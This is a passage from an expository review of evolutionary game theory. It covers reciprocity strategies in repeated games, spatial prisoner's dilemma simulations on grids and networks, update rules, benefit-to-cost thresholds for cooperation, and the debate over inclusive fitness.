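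Tkadlec and colleagues found that mutation promotes cooperation even when it does not favour extreme values. The near-maximum payoffs at very high costs, however, may depend on that assumption. They also require few errors and selection that is neither very weak nor extremely strong. In Nowak's simulations, efficiency fell in some games when the minimum error rate approached 1%. Another assumption is that a mutant can adopt any strategy, however different from its previous one. García and Traulsen had found less cooperation when mutation made only limited changes.

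Having each player choose 100 partners instead of 1 made no visible difference, and neither did ending matches after 1,000 rounds on average. Updating players one at a time gave similar results.

### Longer memory

Remembering more rounds allows players to punish a defection for longer. WSLS belongs to a family called all-or-none strategies, under which a player cooperates only if both players made the same move as each other in every one of the last k rounds. WSLS is the case k = 1. After a defection, two players using the same all-or-none strategy defect for k rounds and then resume cooperation. A defector gains c once and loses b − c in each round of punishment, so cheating does not pay if

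k ≥ c/(b − c).

At b/c = 1.2, players have to remember five rounds. Nowak cites the same figure but points out that evolution might not find such strategies. A strategy with a memory of n rounds needs 4ⁿ probabilities, or 64 for three rounds. Even if every probability is 0 or 1, there are 65,536 strategies with a memory of two rounds and about 18 billion billion with a memory of three.

This benefit of memory is consistent with Press and Dyson's proof that a longer memory gives no advantage against an opponent with a shorter one, because their proof concerns a single match. In a population, as Stewart and Plotkin point out, a strategy's success also depends on how it does against itself, and two players with long memories can cooperate in ways that players with short memories cannot.

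Players can also respond to a long history by keeping a count instead of remembering each round. Under cumulative reciprocity, a player counts both players' defections and defects only if the other player's total exceeds its own by more than a set amount. An isolated mistake then need not provoke retaliation. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different count, which rises when the players make the same move and falls when they do not. A player cooperates only when the count is at its maximum, and if the players' moves then differ, the count resets to zero. This strategy is an equilibrium if the maximum is at least c/(b − c), the same threshold as for all-or-none strategies.

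Players using coordinated reciprocity still cooperate at high rates when their maximums differ, whereas two all-or-none players with different memory lengths often fail to cooperate at all. Coordinated reciprocity does slightly worse when cumulative reciprocity is its only competitor. But ALLC can drift into a population that uses cumulative reciprocity, and coordinated reciprocity then takes over in the three-strategy model by Zhang and colleagues. These comparisons start with the strategies already present, so they don't show how often mutation would produce them.

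### Taking turns

Many exchanges happen in turns, as when vampire bats share blood or primates groom each other, so each individual can respond to what the other has just done. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, note that TFT and WSLS can fail in such exchanges.

If two TFT players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they copy each other's defections, and both defect until another mistake occurs. WSLS players cooperate only if the last two moves match. After the mistake their moves run D, D, C, D, D, C and so on, so they defect two thirds of the time and never recover on their own. GTFT still works because either player may forgive on any turn.

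When players take turns, payoffs are fixed and no one makes errors, Sun and colleagues' conditions for partners are the same as Akin's inequalities for simultaneous moves. WSLS therefore still counts as a partner when b ≥ 2c, even though a single mistake ends its cooperation.

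## Simulations of cooperators and defectors on a grid

Strategies for the repeated game depend on remembering what a partner did. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published simulations in which cooperation lasted among players with no memory, because each played only with its neighbours.

### Nowak and May's model

Each cell of a square grid holds one player, who always cooperates or always defects. Every generation has two steps:

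1. Each player plays once with each of its eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and once with itself. It adds up the nine payoffs.
2. Each cell takes on the type of the highest scorer among its occupant and the eight neighbours. All cells change at the same moment.

The payoffs are R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0, where b is the temptation payoff, not the benefit in the donation game. A player facing a defector gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so the game is a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma.

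A cooperator scores one point for each cooperator among its eight neighbours and one point for playing itself. A defector scores b points for each cooperating neighbour and nothing for playing itself. Chance affects only the starting arrangement.

### Why neither type wins when b is between 1.8 and 2

Whether a type spreads depends on the shape of the boundary between the two:

| Boundary | Best cooperator's score | Best defector's score | Result |
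|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a large defector block | 9 | 5b | Defectors spread if b > 1.8 |
| Two-by-two cooperator block | 4 | 2b | Cooperators spread if b < 2 |
| Straight border | 6 | 3b | Cooperators spread if b < 2 |

A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5b. The cooperators next to it also have neighbours further out who meet only cooperators and score 9, so the corner defector converts them only if 5b > 9. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member scores 4, and no defector outside touches more than two of them. If 4 > 2b, all twelve surrounding defectors switch and the block becomes four by four. At a straight border, each defector scores 3b and the cooperators facing it score 6, so the defectors switch if 6 > 3b.

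When b is between 1.8 and 2, defectors advance from corners and cooperators advance along straight edges. A single defector in a field of cooperators scores 8b and takes over its eight neighbours. The resulting three-by-three block grows to five by five. In the next generation its corners push outwards again, but cooperators retake the middle cell of each side. Repeating these steps produces symmetrical, ever-changing patterns that Nowak and May called "evolutionary kaleidoscopes".

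From a random start, the patterns are irregular and keep shifting. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up, but the cooperators' long-run share stays near 0.32. It would fall to zero in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, attribute the steady share to a balance between the two kinds of invasion, and note that it hardly depends on the starting arrangement.

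Defectors also limit their own success at lower temptations. With b = 1.2, a lone defector scores 9.6 and spreads to its eight neighbours. The corners of the new block then score only 6, because defectors have replaced some of the cooperators they could exploit, and the block shrinks back to a single cell.

### Why cooperation levels form plateaus

The level of cooperation changes in steps as b rises. A cooperator's score is a whole number and a defector's is b times a whole number, so a small change in b matters only if it reverses a comparison between two such scores. This happens at fractions such as 9/8, 8/5 and 9/5. No such fraction lies between 9/5 and 2, so a grid with the same starting arrangement evolves identically at b = 1.81 and b = 1.99.

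Cooperation survives at higher values of the temptation, b, because defectors cannot invade some small groups of cooperators. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) ran the model without self-interaction, which shifts the range of b where cooperators and defectors both spread to between 8/5 and 5/3. Each of the 1,000 runs per value of b lasted 100 generations on a grid of 10,000 cells. Cooperators made up 43% of the population at b = 1.60, 21% at both 1.65 and 1.66, and 0.02% at 1.67.

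Above 5/3, every surviving group was a filled rectangle at least three cells wide and three cells long. In a three-by-three block, the centre scores 8, the middle of each side 5 and each corner 3, while the best-placed defector outside scores 3b:

- If b < 5/3, the sides outscore the defectors and the block grows.
- If b is between 5/3 and 8/3, the sides no longer win over defectors, but every cooperator in the block still has the centre to copy. The block neither grows nor shrinks.
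- If b > 8/3, defectors outscore even the centre and the block collapses.

Because the block survives unchanged throughout the middle range, cooperation does not disappear as b rises from 5/3 to 2, but it stays extremely rare. A level of 0.02% averages about two cells per grid, and the smallest block has nine, so most runs must have ended without any cooperators. The level also declines slightly as b approaches 2, because stray cooperators nearby raise defectors' scores and can destroy a block before it is complete.

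The cause of the drop just below 5/3 is less clear. Segovia-Martin attributes it to slow growth, because three-by-three blocks can still expand but irregular groups no longer do, and many clusters have not finished growing after 100 generations. Szabó and Fáth describe the same range as a lasting balance between invasions. Longer runs would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Updating one cell at a time

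Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that few natural populations have members that all change at the same time. They repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a 99-by-99 grid with a single defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced the kaleidoscopic patterns. When they let at most one cell change at a time, every cell was defecting within about a hundred generations, and they reported the same outcome whenever the grid started with at least one defector.

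The scores at a straight border show why timing matters. Suppose a single border defector switches to cooperation. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three and score 4b, while the new cooperator's best cooperating neighbour scores 7. If b is above 1.75, the new cooperator's most successful neighbour is a defector, so it switches back on its next turn. At these payoffs, cooperators can advance only if all the defectors along the border switch at once, whereas defectors at corners can advance individually.

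Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994) that their main results hold in continuous time. They reported that the results also hold when cells lie at random positions in two or three dimensions, and when the highest scorer is likelier to win a cell but not certain to. Their companion paper, *More Spatial Games*, adds that a strategy can decline steadily to extinction on a grid even though its average payoff is higher than its rival's. This can happen because players compare themselves with neighbours, while the average includes many individuals far from any boundary between the strategies.

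The two sides were largely describing games with different payoffs. Huberman and Glance showed that the best-known patterns depend on simultaneous updating, but they did not show that cooperation always does. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) later compared simultaneous updating with updating one player at a time across 1,681 games. The outcomes were usually similar, but Huberman and Glance's payoffs fell in one of the few regions where the outcomes differed. According to Wang and colleagues, updating one player at a time has since become the mainstream choice.

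Huberman and Glance also let players respond to out-of-date scores. Longer delays led to more cooperation, so some departures from simultaneous updating harm cooperation less than others.

### Noise and neighbourhoods

Real individuals do not always copy their most successful neighbour. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), Szabó and Tőke instead applied the pairwise comparison rule to a randomly chosen player and one random neighbour. Their noise parameter, K, is the inverse of selection strength. At low K, a player nearly always copies a neighbour with a higher payoff and rarely copies one with a lower payoff. At high K, payoffs hardly affect whether the player copies the neighbour.

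Cooperators still survived, but over a narrower range of temptations. The table compares their results with those of the deterministic model and with later simulations that Szabó and Fáth describe:

| Neighbours | Plays itself | Updating | Cooperation lasts up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | All at once, copy the best | b = 2 (isolated blocks up to 3) |
| 8 | No | All at once, copy the best | b = 1.67 (isolated blocks up to 2.67) |
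| 8 | Yes | One at a time, K from 0.02 to 0.5 | below b = 1.4 |
| 4 | Yes | One at a time, K = 0.1 | b = 1.85 |
| 4 | Yes | One at a time, K = 0.5 | b = 1.66 |
| 4 | No | One at a time, K = 0.4 | b = 1.07 |

Letting players also play against themselves makes a large difference, because it gives each cooperator an extra point and each defector nothing. The extra point matters most when players have few neighbours. Without it, cooperation survives with four neighbours only if defecting against a cooperator scores at most about 7% more than cooperating with one.

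Noise can also help cooperators. At low temptations it removes the isolated defectors that persist in the deterministic model. In the four-neighbour model with self-interaction and noise K = 0.5, cooperators eliminated defectors when the temptation b was below about 1.27. Szabó and Fáth report that on a four-neighbour grid without self-interaction, cooperation does best at intermediate noise. At b = 1.03, cooperation lasts only if K is between about 0.08 and 1.15.

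This dependence on noise changes if a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, forming triangles in the network. On a grid with eight neighbours, cooperation can survive even as noise approaches zero. Roca and colleagues argue that triangles have this effect because, in a network with many of them, a neighbour converted by a cooperator is probably linked to other members of the same cluster, so it immediately has several cooperating partners. Four-neighbour grids contain no triangles, and Roca and colleagues found that these grids gave much the same results as random networks in which everyone has four neighbours.

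### How much depends on the copying rule

*Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) compared three rules for changing strategy. Under the first, players copied their best-scoring neighbour. Under the second, they copied a better-scoring neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in scores. Under the third, each player either kept its own strategy or copied a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to their scores, so players sometimes copied a neighbour who had done worse.

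Hauert concluded that space helps cooperators in a small but important part of the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, cooperators with eight neighbours and no self-interaction can advance along a straight edge if

T < S + 5/3.

In the donation game, this means the benefit must be more than four times the cost. The assortment condition gives the same threshold, because five of the eight neighbours of a cooperator at the edge cooperate, compared with three of a defector's, a difference of one quarter. Cooperators therefore cannot advance with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and Hauert found that Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also lead to universal defection. Mathematical analysis of a different rule under weak selection shows that the benefit-to-cost ratio must instead exceed the number of neighbours.

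Cooperators survived in a narrower range as Hauert added randomness to the copying rule, and under the third rule they could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma. Static blocks were especially fragile. Even so, Hauert described the overall conclusions as fairly robust and almost independent of whether cells changed together or one at a time.

Roca and colleagues disputed this. Hauert's simulations ran for 48 generations on a 51-by-51 grid, but Roca's group found that random copying rules need well over a thousand generations to settle. Hauert had acknowledged that short runs tend to overestimate the rarer type. Roca's group simulated 10,000 players for 10,000 generations, with 100 runs for each game. Across the prisoner's dilemmas they studied, only copying the best neighbour substantially increased cooperation.

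This is compatible with the cooperation that Szabó and Tőke found under noisy copying. Roca and colleagues averaged over games with temptations from 1 to 2 and sucker's payoffs from −1 to 0, so cooperators' survival in a narrow strip near T = 1 and S = 0 barely affects their average. Grids can protect unconditional cooperators under many rules, but usually only when the gain from defecting and the loss from being exploited are both small. The protection is also weaker when selection is weak.

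The benefit of space was much more robust in the stag hunt, a game in which the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate and the best reply to defection is to defect. Cooperators in that game start to spread once they make up a large enough share of a neighborhood, which can happen when a cluster forms by chance. The choice between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection has the same structure when matches are long enough.

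### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can dig or wait. In one example, each driver gains 3 points for getting home, and clearing the road takes 1 point from a lone digger or half a point from each driver if both dig. Two diggers earn 2.5 points each. If only one digs, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 3. If neither digs, both earn nothing. The payoffs rank as T > R > S > P, so digging alone is better than staying stuck.

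The best choice is therefore the opposite of the other driver's. Biologists call a game with this payoff ranking the hawk–dove game. In a well-mixed population, selection leads to a mixture of the two types, here with 80% cooperators.

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, even though this game is more favorable to cooperators than the prisoner's dilemma. On their grid, space raised cooperation slightly when the temptation to defect was low, but reduced it when the temptation was medium or high. Hauert has since written that spatial structure may even eliminate cooperation in this game.

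EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial on evolutionary games, attributes this to the advantage of doing the opposite of one's neighbours, so cooperators form thin, branching clusters instead of the compact ones that protect them in the prisoner's dilemma. In a related explanation, Roca and colleagues point out that clustered cooperators have a larger share of cooperating neighbours than the population average. In the example, cooperating earns a higher payoff than defecting only while fewer than 80% of a player's neighbours cooperate. Clustered cooperators can reach that limit while cooperators still make up less than 80% of the whole population.

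However, the contrast with Nowak and May's result comes partly from the copying rules. Nowak and May had players copy their best-scoring neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli used a probabilistic rule. When Timothy Killingback and Doebeli applied the copy-the-best rule to the hawk–dove game in 1996, spatial structure favoured cooperators. Roca and colleagues also point out that Nowak and May's payoffs lie on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the hawk–dove game, and that results don't change abruptly at this border if the copying rule stays the same.

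The timing of updates can also matter. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations* describes a version in which each player cooperates with its own fixed probability. In that version, space promotes cooperation in the snowdrift game if players update one at a time and inhibits it if they all update together. Hauert and Doebeli's result therefore shows that space does not always favour cooperation, but not that it always inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game.

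### Networks with hubs

On a grid, every player has the same number of neighbours. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco instead simulated scale-free networks, in which most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. With an average of four neighbours per player, cooperation remained high for temptations up to b = 2, far above the values at which it persists on grids under similar rules.

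Szabó and Fáth illustrate the mechanism with two linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting. Each has 49 other neighbours, half of them cooperators at the start. With b = 1.5 and no self-interaction, the defecting hub begins with about 38 points and the cooperating hub with about 25. Both score far more than their poorly connected neighbours, so the neighbours copy them. As a result, the defecting hub loses the cooperators it was exploiting and the cooperating hub gains partners. The cooperating hub eventually scores more, and the defecting hub copies it.

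The mechanism requires each player's score to be the sum of its payoffs, so that a hub earns more by playing more games. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, tested this by gradually changing the score from the sum to the average per neighbour. Cooperation declined steadily to the level of networks where everyone has the same number of links. Cooperators still occupied the hubs even when overall cooperation was only moderate.

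The difference in cooperation between summed and averaged payoffs depends on how densely the network is connected. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) reports simulations that began with few cooperators. Adding links reduced cooperation when players summed their payoffs but increased it when they averaged them, so the difference narrowed. In earlier simulations reviewed by Szabó and Fáth, more links increased cooperation with summed payoffs, so the starting share of cooperators may matter too.

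*Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* warns that averaging payoffs may artificially reduce the influence of hubs, but that summing them makes the result depend on an arbitrary zero point. If every payoff rises by one point, a hub with 50 neighbours gains 50 points and a player with 2 neighbours gains 2, although the game itself has not changed. In the same simulations, networks with summed payoffs usually recovered from mutations to defection, except when the mutations struck hubs, in which case a considerable number of runs ended before cooperation had returned to its earlier level.

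## Mathematical analysis of cooperation on networks

The results of spatial game simulations depend on how players copy their neighbours and how strongly payoffs affect the copying. When payoffs have only a slight effect, theorists can instead calculate the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperators. Most of these calculations concern the donation game between players who always cooperate or always defect. Selection favours cooperators if a single cooperator, placed at a random site among defectors, has a fixation probability above 1/N, where N is the population size.

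### Three update rules

The result depends on the update rule, which determines who competes with whom:

- **Death-birth:** A random individual dies. Its neighbours compete for the empty site, and each wins with a probability proportional to its fitness.
- **Birth-death:** One individual from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness. Its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
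- **Pairwise comparison:** A random individual compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour, and is more likely to copy the neighbour if the neighbour earned more.

These rules have almost the same effect in a well-mixed population but not on a network. The reason is easiest to see on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. The descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken row, so the number of cooperators can change only at the ends of the row.

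Under death-birth, the end of the row can move when an individual on either side of the border dies. With b = 3 and c = 1, the two neighbours competing for the empty site have these total payoffs:

| Who dies | Competing cooperator | Competing defector |
|---|---|---|
| Border defector | b − 2c = 1 | 0 |
| Border cooperator | 2b − 2c = 4 | b = 3 |

The cooperator is ahead by b − 2c in both cases. In a large population, the row therefore tends to grow if b/c is above 2.

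Under birth-death updating, the row of cooperators grows when the border cooperator reproduces across the border and shrinks when the border defector does. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator earns b − 2c = 1 and the defector earns b = 3. A larger benefit doesn't help the cooperator, because each of the two has one cooperating neighbour and so both payoffs rise equally. Pairwise comparison compares the same two players, so defectors advance under that rule too.

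### Why b/c has to exceed the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, extended the result for death-birth to regular networks, in which every individual has the same number of neighbours, k. They found that selection favours cooperators if

b/c > k.

On most regular networks, the descendants of one cooperator break up into clusters of so many shapes that direct calculation is infeasible. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks only the share of cooperators, x, and the types of neighbouring pairs, and uses the pairs to estimate everything about larger groups.

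As in the assortment condition, let p be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and q the probability that a defector's neighbour does. Under weak selection, p and q settle long before x changes much. Without selection, a cooperator is as likely to replace a defector as the reverse, so x doesn't tend to rise or fall, and weak selection adds only a slight tendency. Clusters form even without selection, because every newcomer has the same type as the neighbour it descends from.

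The level at which clustering settles follows from counting links between cooperators:

1. When a cooperator's offspring fills a defector's site, it gains a link to its parent. Each of the site's other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q, so the population gains 1 + (k − 1)q such links on average.
2. When a defector's offspring fills a cooperator's site, one neighbour of the site is the defecting parent. Each of the others cooperates with probability p, so the population loses (k − 1)p links.

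Without selection these events are equally common, and clustering stops changing when the gains equal the losses:

p − q = 1/(k − 1).

The average over all individuals' neighbours must also equal x, so xp + (1 − x)q = x. Together, these equations give

p = (k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

When each individual has four neighbours and 10% of the population cooperates, on average 40% of a cooperator's neighbours also cooperate, compared with about 7% of a defector's neighbours. Even when cooperators are extremely rare, about a third of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate once its descendants have had time to form a cluster.

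Suppose that a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among these than the defector. The individual that died treated both alike, so the cooperator received on average b more than the defector, but it lost c for each of its k neighbours. Its average payoff is therefore higher than the defector's if b > kc.

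This threshold is higher than the assortment condition alone implies. Substituting p − q = 1/(k − 1) into b(p − q) > c gives b/c > k − 1, the condition for cooperators to earn more than defectors on average. But two rivals for a site share a neighbour, so their surroundings are more alike than those of a random cooperator and a random defector. With four neighbours and b/c = 3.5, cooperators have the higher average payoff, but selection still opposes them.

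With b = 3 and c = 1, the rule requires fewer than three neighbours, so among regular networks only a ring will do.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with a million simulation runs per setting, on networks of 100 and 500 individuals. It fitted well on rings, grids and random regular networks. On networks where the number of neighbours varied, they used the average for k, and the fit was somewhat worse. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary for cooperators to do better than a neutral mutant, but it was not quite sufficient in these finite populations.

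They also studied an imitation rule, under which a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. This rule raises the threshold to k + 2. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than cooperators there and are therefore less likely to change strategy.

### Why the other two rules favour defectors

The argument for the ring carries over to any regular network. Under birth-death and pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator again has one more cooperator among them than the defector has. But the defector also receives help from the cooperator it competes with, while the cooperator receives none from the defector. Both therefore receive the same help in total, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc, the cost of helping its k neighbours.

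Under death-birth updating, individuals help their neighbours and compete with those two links away, whereas under the other two rules they compete with the neighbours they help. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes cooperation as impossible on regular networks under those two rules unless the payoffs can change.

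### Finite regular networks

Pair approximation assumes an infinite network without triangles. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, give the exact weak-selection threshold under death-birth for a regular network of N individuals:

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For 100 individuals with four neighbours each, this is 98/23, or about 4.3. The threshold approaches k as the population grows, but much more slowly when individuals have many neighbours:

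| Neighbours (k) | Threshold, N = 100 | Threshold, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.11 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 20.8 |
| 50 | none | 55.4 |
| 99 | −99 | 123 |

In a population of 100, cooperation has no positive threshold once each individual has 50 or more neighbours. When each individual has 99 neighbours, the population is well-mixed.

The formula does not depend on the number of triangles in the network. A large grid with eight neighbours per player has many triangles, and its threshold is still close to 8, so assuming there are none is harmless for the donation game under death-birth updating. The assumption does matter for games with more than two players. Wang and colleagues point out that the exact condition for the public goods game, in which groups share the benefits of their members' contributions, depends on the number of triangles, which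 pair approximation misses. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) found that approximations of this kind agreed with simulations on rings and random regular networks but differed systematically on some others.

The threshold for the donation game also determines the outcome of other two-player games. Under weak selection, a cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a defector is to take over one of cooperators if

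σR + S > T + σP, where σ = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1).

On a large regular network where each individual has k neighbours, the structure coefficient under death-birth updating is σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). For Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, weak selection favours cooperation over defection only if σ exceeds 2.5. A ring (k = 2) meets this condition with σ = 3, but a network with k = 3 does not, because its σ is 2.

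### Random walks on any network

For networks where individuals have different numbers of neighbours, Allen and colleagues derived the threshold by tracing ancestry backwards in time. Without selection, each parent occupied a random site neighbouring its offspring's. An individual's ancestry therefore follows a random walk, which moves to a random neighbouring site at every step. If the walks from two individuals meet, the two share an ancestor and, without mutation, have the same type.

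The meeting time τᵢⱼ is the expected number of steps until walks from sites i and j meet, when one of the two walkers, picked at random, moves at each step. It is zero if i and j are the same site. Otherwise,

τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ × (average of τ between i's neighbours and j) + ½ × (average of τ between i and j's neighbours).

Writing one such equation for each pair of sites gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve. Allen and colleagues proved that τᵢⱼ also equals the expected time that sites i and j hold different types, from when the mutant appears until one type has taken over. Pairs of sites with short meeting times therefore usually hold the same type.

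Let τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ be the average meeting times between the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. The starting sites are random, but sites with more links count for more. Let T be the expected time until one type takes over. Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator does better than an individual two steps away, its typical rival under death-birth:

−cT + b(T − τ₁) > −c(T − τ₂) + b(T − τ₃).

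On the left, the cooperator pays c the whole time and receives b while its neighbour also cooperates. On the right, the rival pays c while it cooperates, and receives b while its own neighbour does. That neighbour is three steps away from the original cooperator. T cancels, and if τ₃ is greater than τ₁ the threshold is

(b/c)* = τ₂/(τ₃ − τ₁).

For regular networks, Meng and Masuda (2022), in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, list τ₁ = N − 1, τ₂ = N − 2 and τ₃ = N + N/k − 3. With 100 individuals and four neighbours each, these are 99, 98 and 122, which again give 98/23.

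Under birth-death and pairwise comparison, the rival is one step away instead of two. The threshold on a regular network becomes τ₁/(τ₂ − τ₁), which is −(N − 1) for every k. A well-mixed population has the same threshold, so a regular network has no effect on whether weak selection favours cooperation under these rules.

The meeting times also show how much selection helps. To a first approximation, a cooperator's fixation probability is

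ρ = 1/N + (β/2N)[b(τ₃ − τ₁) − cτ₂],

where β is the selection strength and payoffs are averages over neighbours. With N = 100, k = 4, b = 6, c = 1 and β = 0.01, a cooperator takes over about 1.2% of the time and a defector about 0.8%. If mutants of both types are rare and equally common, the population consists of cooperators about 60% of the time. "Favoured by selection" can therefore describe quite a small advantage.

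The mutant's position can matter far more. Without selection, a mutant's fixation probability under death-birth updating is the degree of its site (its number of links) divided by the sum of all degrees in the network. In a star, where one hub is linked to all the other individuals and there are no other links, a neutral mutant at the hub has a 50% chance of taking over, however large the star. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) uses this weighting as the baseline for any starting arrangement, not only for a single mutant at a random site.

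### Stars, strong ties and small changes to a network

Cooperation never has the advantage on a star. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and an outer site, so walks of one and three steps both connect the hub with an outer site. This makes τ₃ equal to τ₁, so no finite benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. Under death-birth updating, cooperators gain no advantage from either kind of death. When the hub dies, the outer individuals compete to replace it. The old hub had helped either all of them or none, so their payoffs differ only in that the cooperators among them have paid c. When an outer individual dies, the hub's offspring replaces it regardless of payoffs.

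Linking stars together can rescue cooperation. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for several such networks, here with very many outer sites per hub:

| Network | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One star | none |
| One star, outer sites linked in pairs | 8 |
| Two stars, hubs linked | 2.5 |
| Many stars, every hub linked to every other | 1.5 |

The outer individuals in the linked stars can only descend from their own hub, so each star comes to consist mostly of one type. A star of cooperators earns more than a star of defectors, which helps cooperation spread from one hub to the other. In the last network the threshold for b/c is below the average number of neighbours, which is close to 2, so cooperation does not require b/c > k on every network.

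Strong ties between pairs help cooperation even more. In a large population where everyone has five neighbours and all links are equally strong, the threshold for b/c is 5. If each individual instead interacts ten times as often with one partner as with each of the other four neighbours, and is also ten times as likely to replace or copy that partner, the threshold falls to about 1.9. Payoffs of b = 3 and c = 1 are then enough. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, generalise this to networks in which every individual's links have the same total strength, and summarise the effect of structure as an "effective degree", or effective number of neighbours.

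Allen and colleagues computed thresholds for 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 individuals. The threshold was positive in 71% of them, and in those it always exceeded the average number of neighbours. But networks with the same average often had very different thresholds, and thresholds could differ even between two networks that matched in how many neighbours each individual had.

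Some real networks had thresholds close to those the simple rule predicts. The threshold was 8.0 for a network of 5,253 people from the Framingham Heart Study, who had 6.5 links each on average, and 48.5 for a Facebook network with 43.7 links per person. The results depend heavily on what counts as a link. Networks of zebras and wild asses that included every observed association behaved much like well-mixed populations, while versions that gave most weight to close ties could support cooperation.

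Meng and Masuda found that removing a single link usually lowered the threshold and adding one tended to raise it. They also developed a faster approximation for finding the link whose removal would help cooperators most, but it predicted the effect of adding links poorly.

*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) notes that a network's critical ratio only partly describes its effect on cooperation. The critical ratio is the ratio at which ρ equals 1/N, but above that point ρ can rise steeply on one network and slowly on another. The network with the lower critical ratio may therefore give cooperators the smaller advantage when b is large.

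### What a negative threshold means

If τ₃ is smaller than τ₁, an increase in b makes cooperators worse off relative to their rivals. Selection can then favour spite, reducing one's own payoff to harm someone else. The formulas represent spite as a donation game with a negative b.

In a well-mixed population of N individuals, cooperators earn c + b/(N − 1) less than defectors. Replacing the benefit b with a harm h changes this difference to c − h/(N − 1), so spiteful individuals do better than the rest when h is more than N − 1 times the cost c. They gain because they never harm themselves, which leaves their rivals with slightly more of the total harm. The harm must be more than three times its cost in a population of four and more than 99 times its cost in a population of 100, so spite is unlikely in large well-mixed populations.

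Negative thresholds are common in small networks. Of the six connected networks of four individuals, only the chain has a positive threshold. Of the 853 connected networks of seven individuals, 400 have a positive threshold, 450 have a negative one and three have none.

### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Ohtsuki and colleagues noted a "beautiful similarity" between b/c > k and Hamilton's rule, b/c > 1/r, and suggested that the number of neighbours is an inverse measure of social relatedness. In 2007, Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter objected in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs* that cooperation in the network models evolves through kin selection, not by a new route. Offspring in these models settle next to their parents, so neighbours are relatives, in the sense that they are more likely than random pairs to have inherited their strategy from a recent common ancestor.

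Lehmann and colleagues supported this by deriving the network results from inclusive fitness. This method adds up the effects of an individual's behaviour on the reproductive success of everyone in the population, including itself, and weights each effect by relatedness. The effects must include competition, because helping a neighbour increases the number of offspring that compete for nearby sites, some of them against the helper's own. By including these effects, Lehmann and colleagues obtained the exact threshold for finite regular networks under death-birth updating, and the k + 2 rule for imitation in large ones.

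Their method also accounts for spite. Because they measure relatedness against the population average, an actor positively related to some individuals must be negatively related to others. For death-birth updating with one individual per site, their condition for helping neighbours is that an offspring's chance of dispersing to a given neighbouring site, 1/k, exceeds 2/N, or equivalently that each individual has fewer than N/2 neighbours, where the threshold stops being positive.

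The similarity to Hamilton's rule is looser than it appears. In the pair approximation, relatedness between neighbours corresponds to p − q, which equals 1/(k − 1), rather than to 1/k. Competition between relatives accounts for the difference. Lehmann and colleagues therefore warn that labelling arbitrary quantities in a model r, b and c does not guarantee that Hamilton's rule will hold. They attribute the success of cooperators to limited dispersal and overlapping generations, both of which biologists already knew to increase relatedness. Generations overlap in the model because only one individual dies at a time, so parents survive alongside their offspring.

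Allen and colleagues later examined which games the translation into inclusive fitness works for. They agree that it works for the donation game, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from itself and its neighbours. In a general game, the effect of one player's move depends on what the other does. For example, two cooperators might achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. The result cannot then be divided into a share for each, so an individual has no inclusive fitness effect of its own. Allen and colleagues mention alternative versions of inclusive fitness that apply to pairs of individuals or to whole lines of descent.

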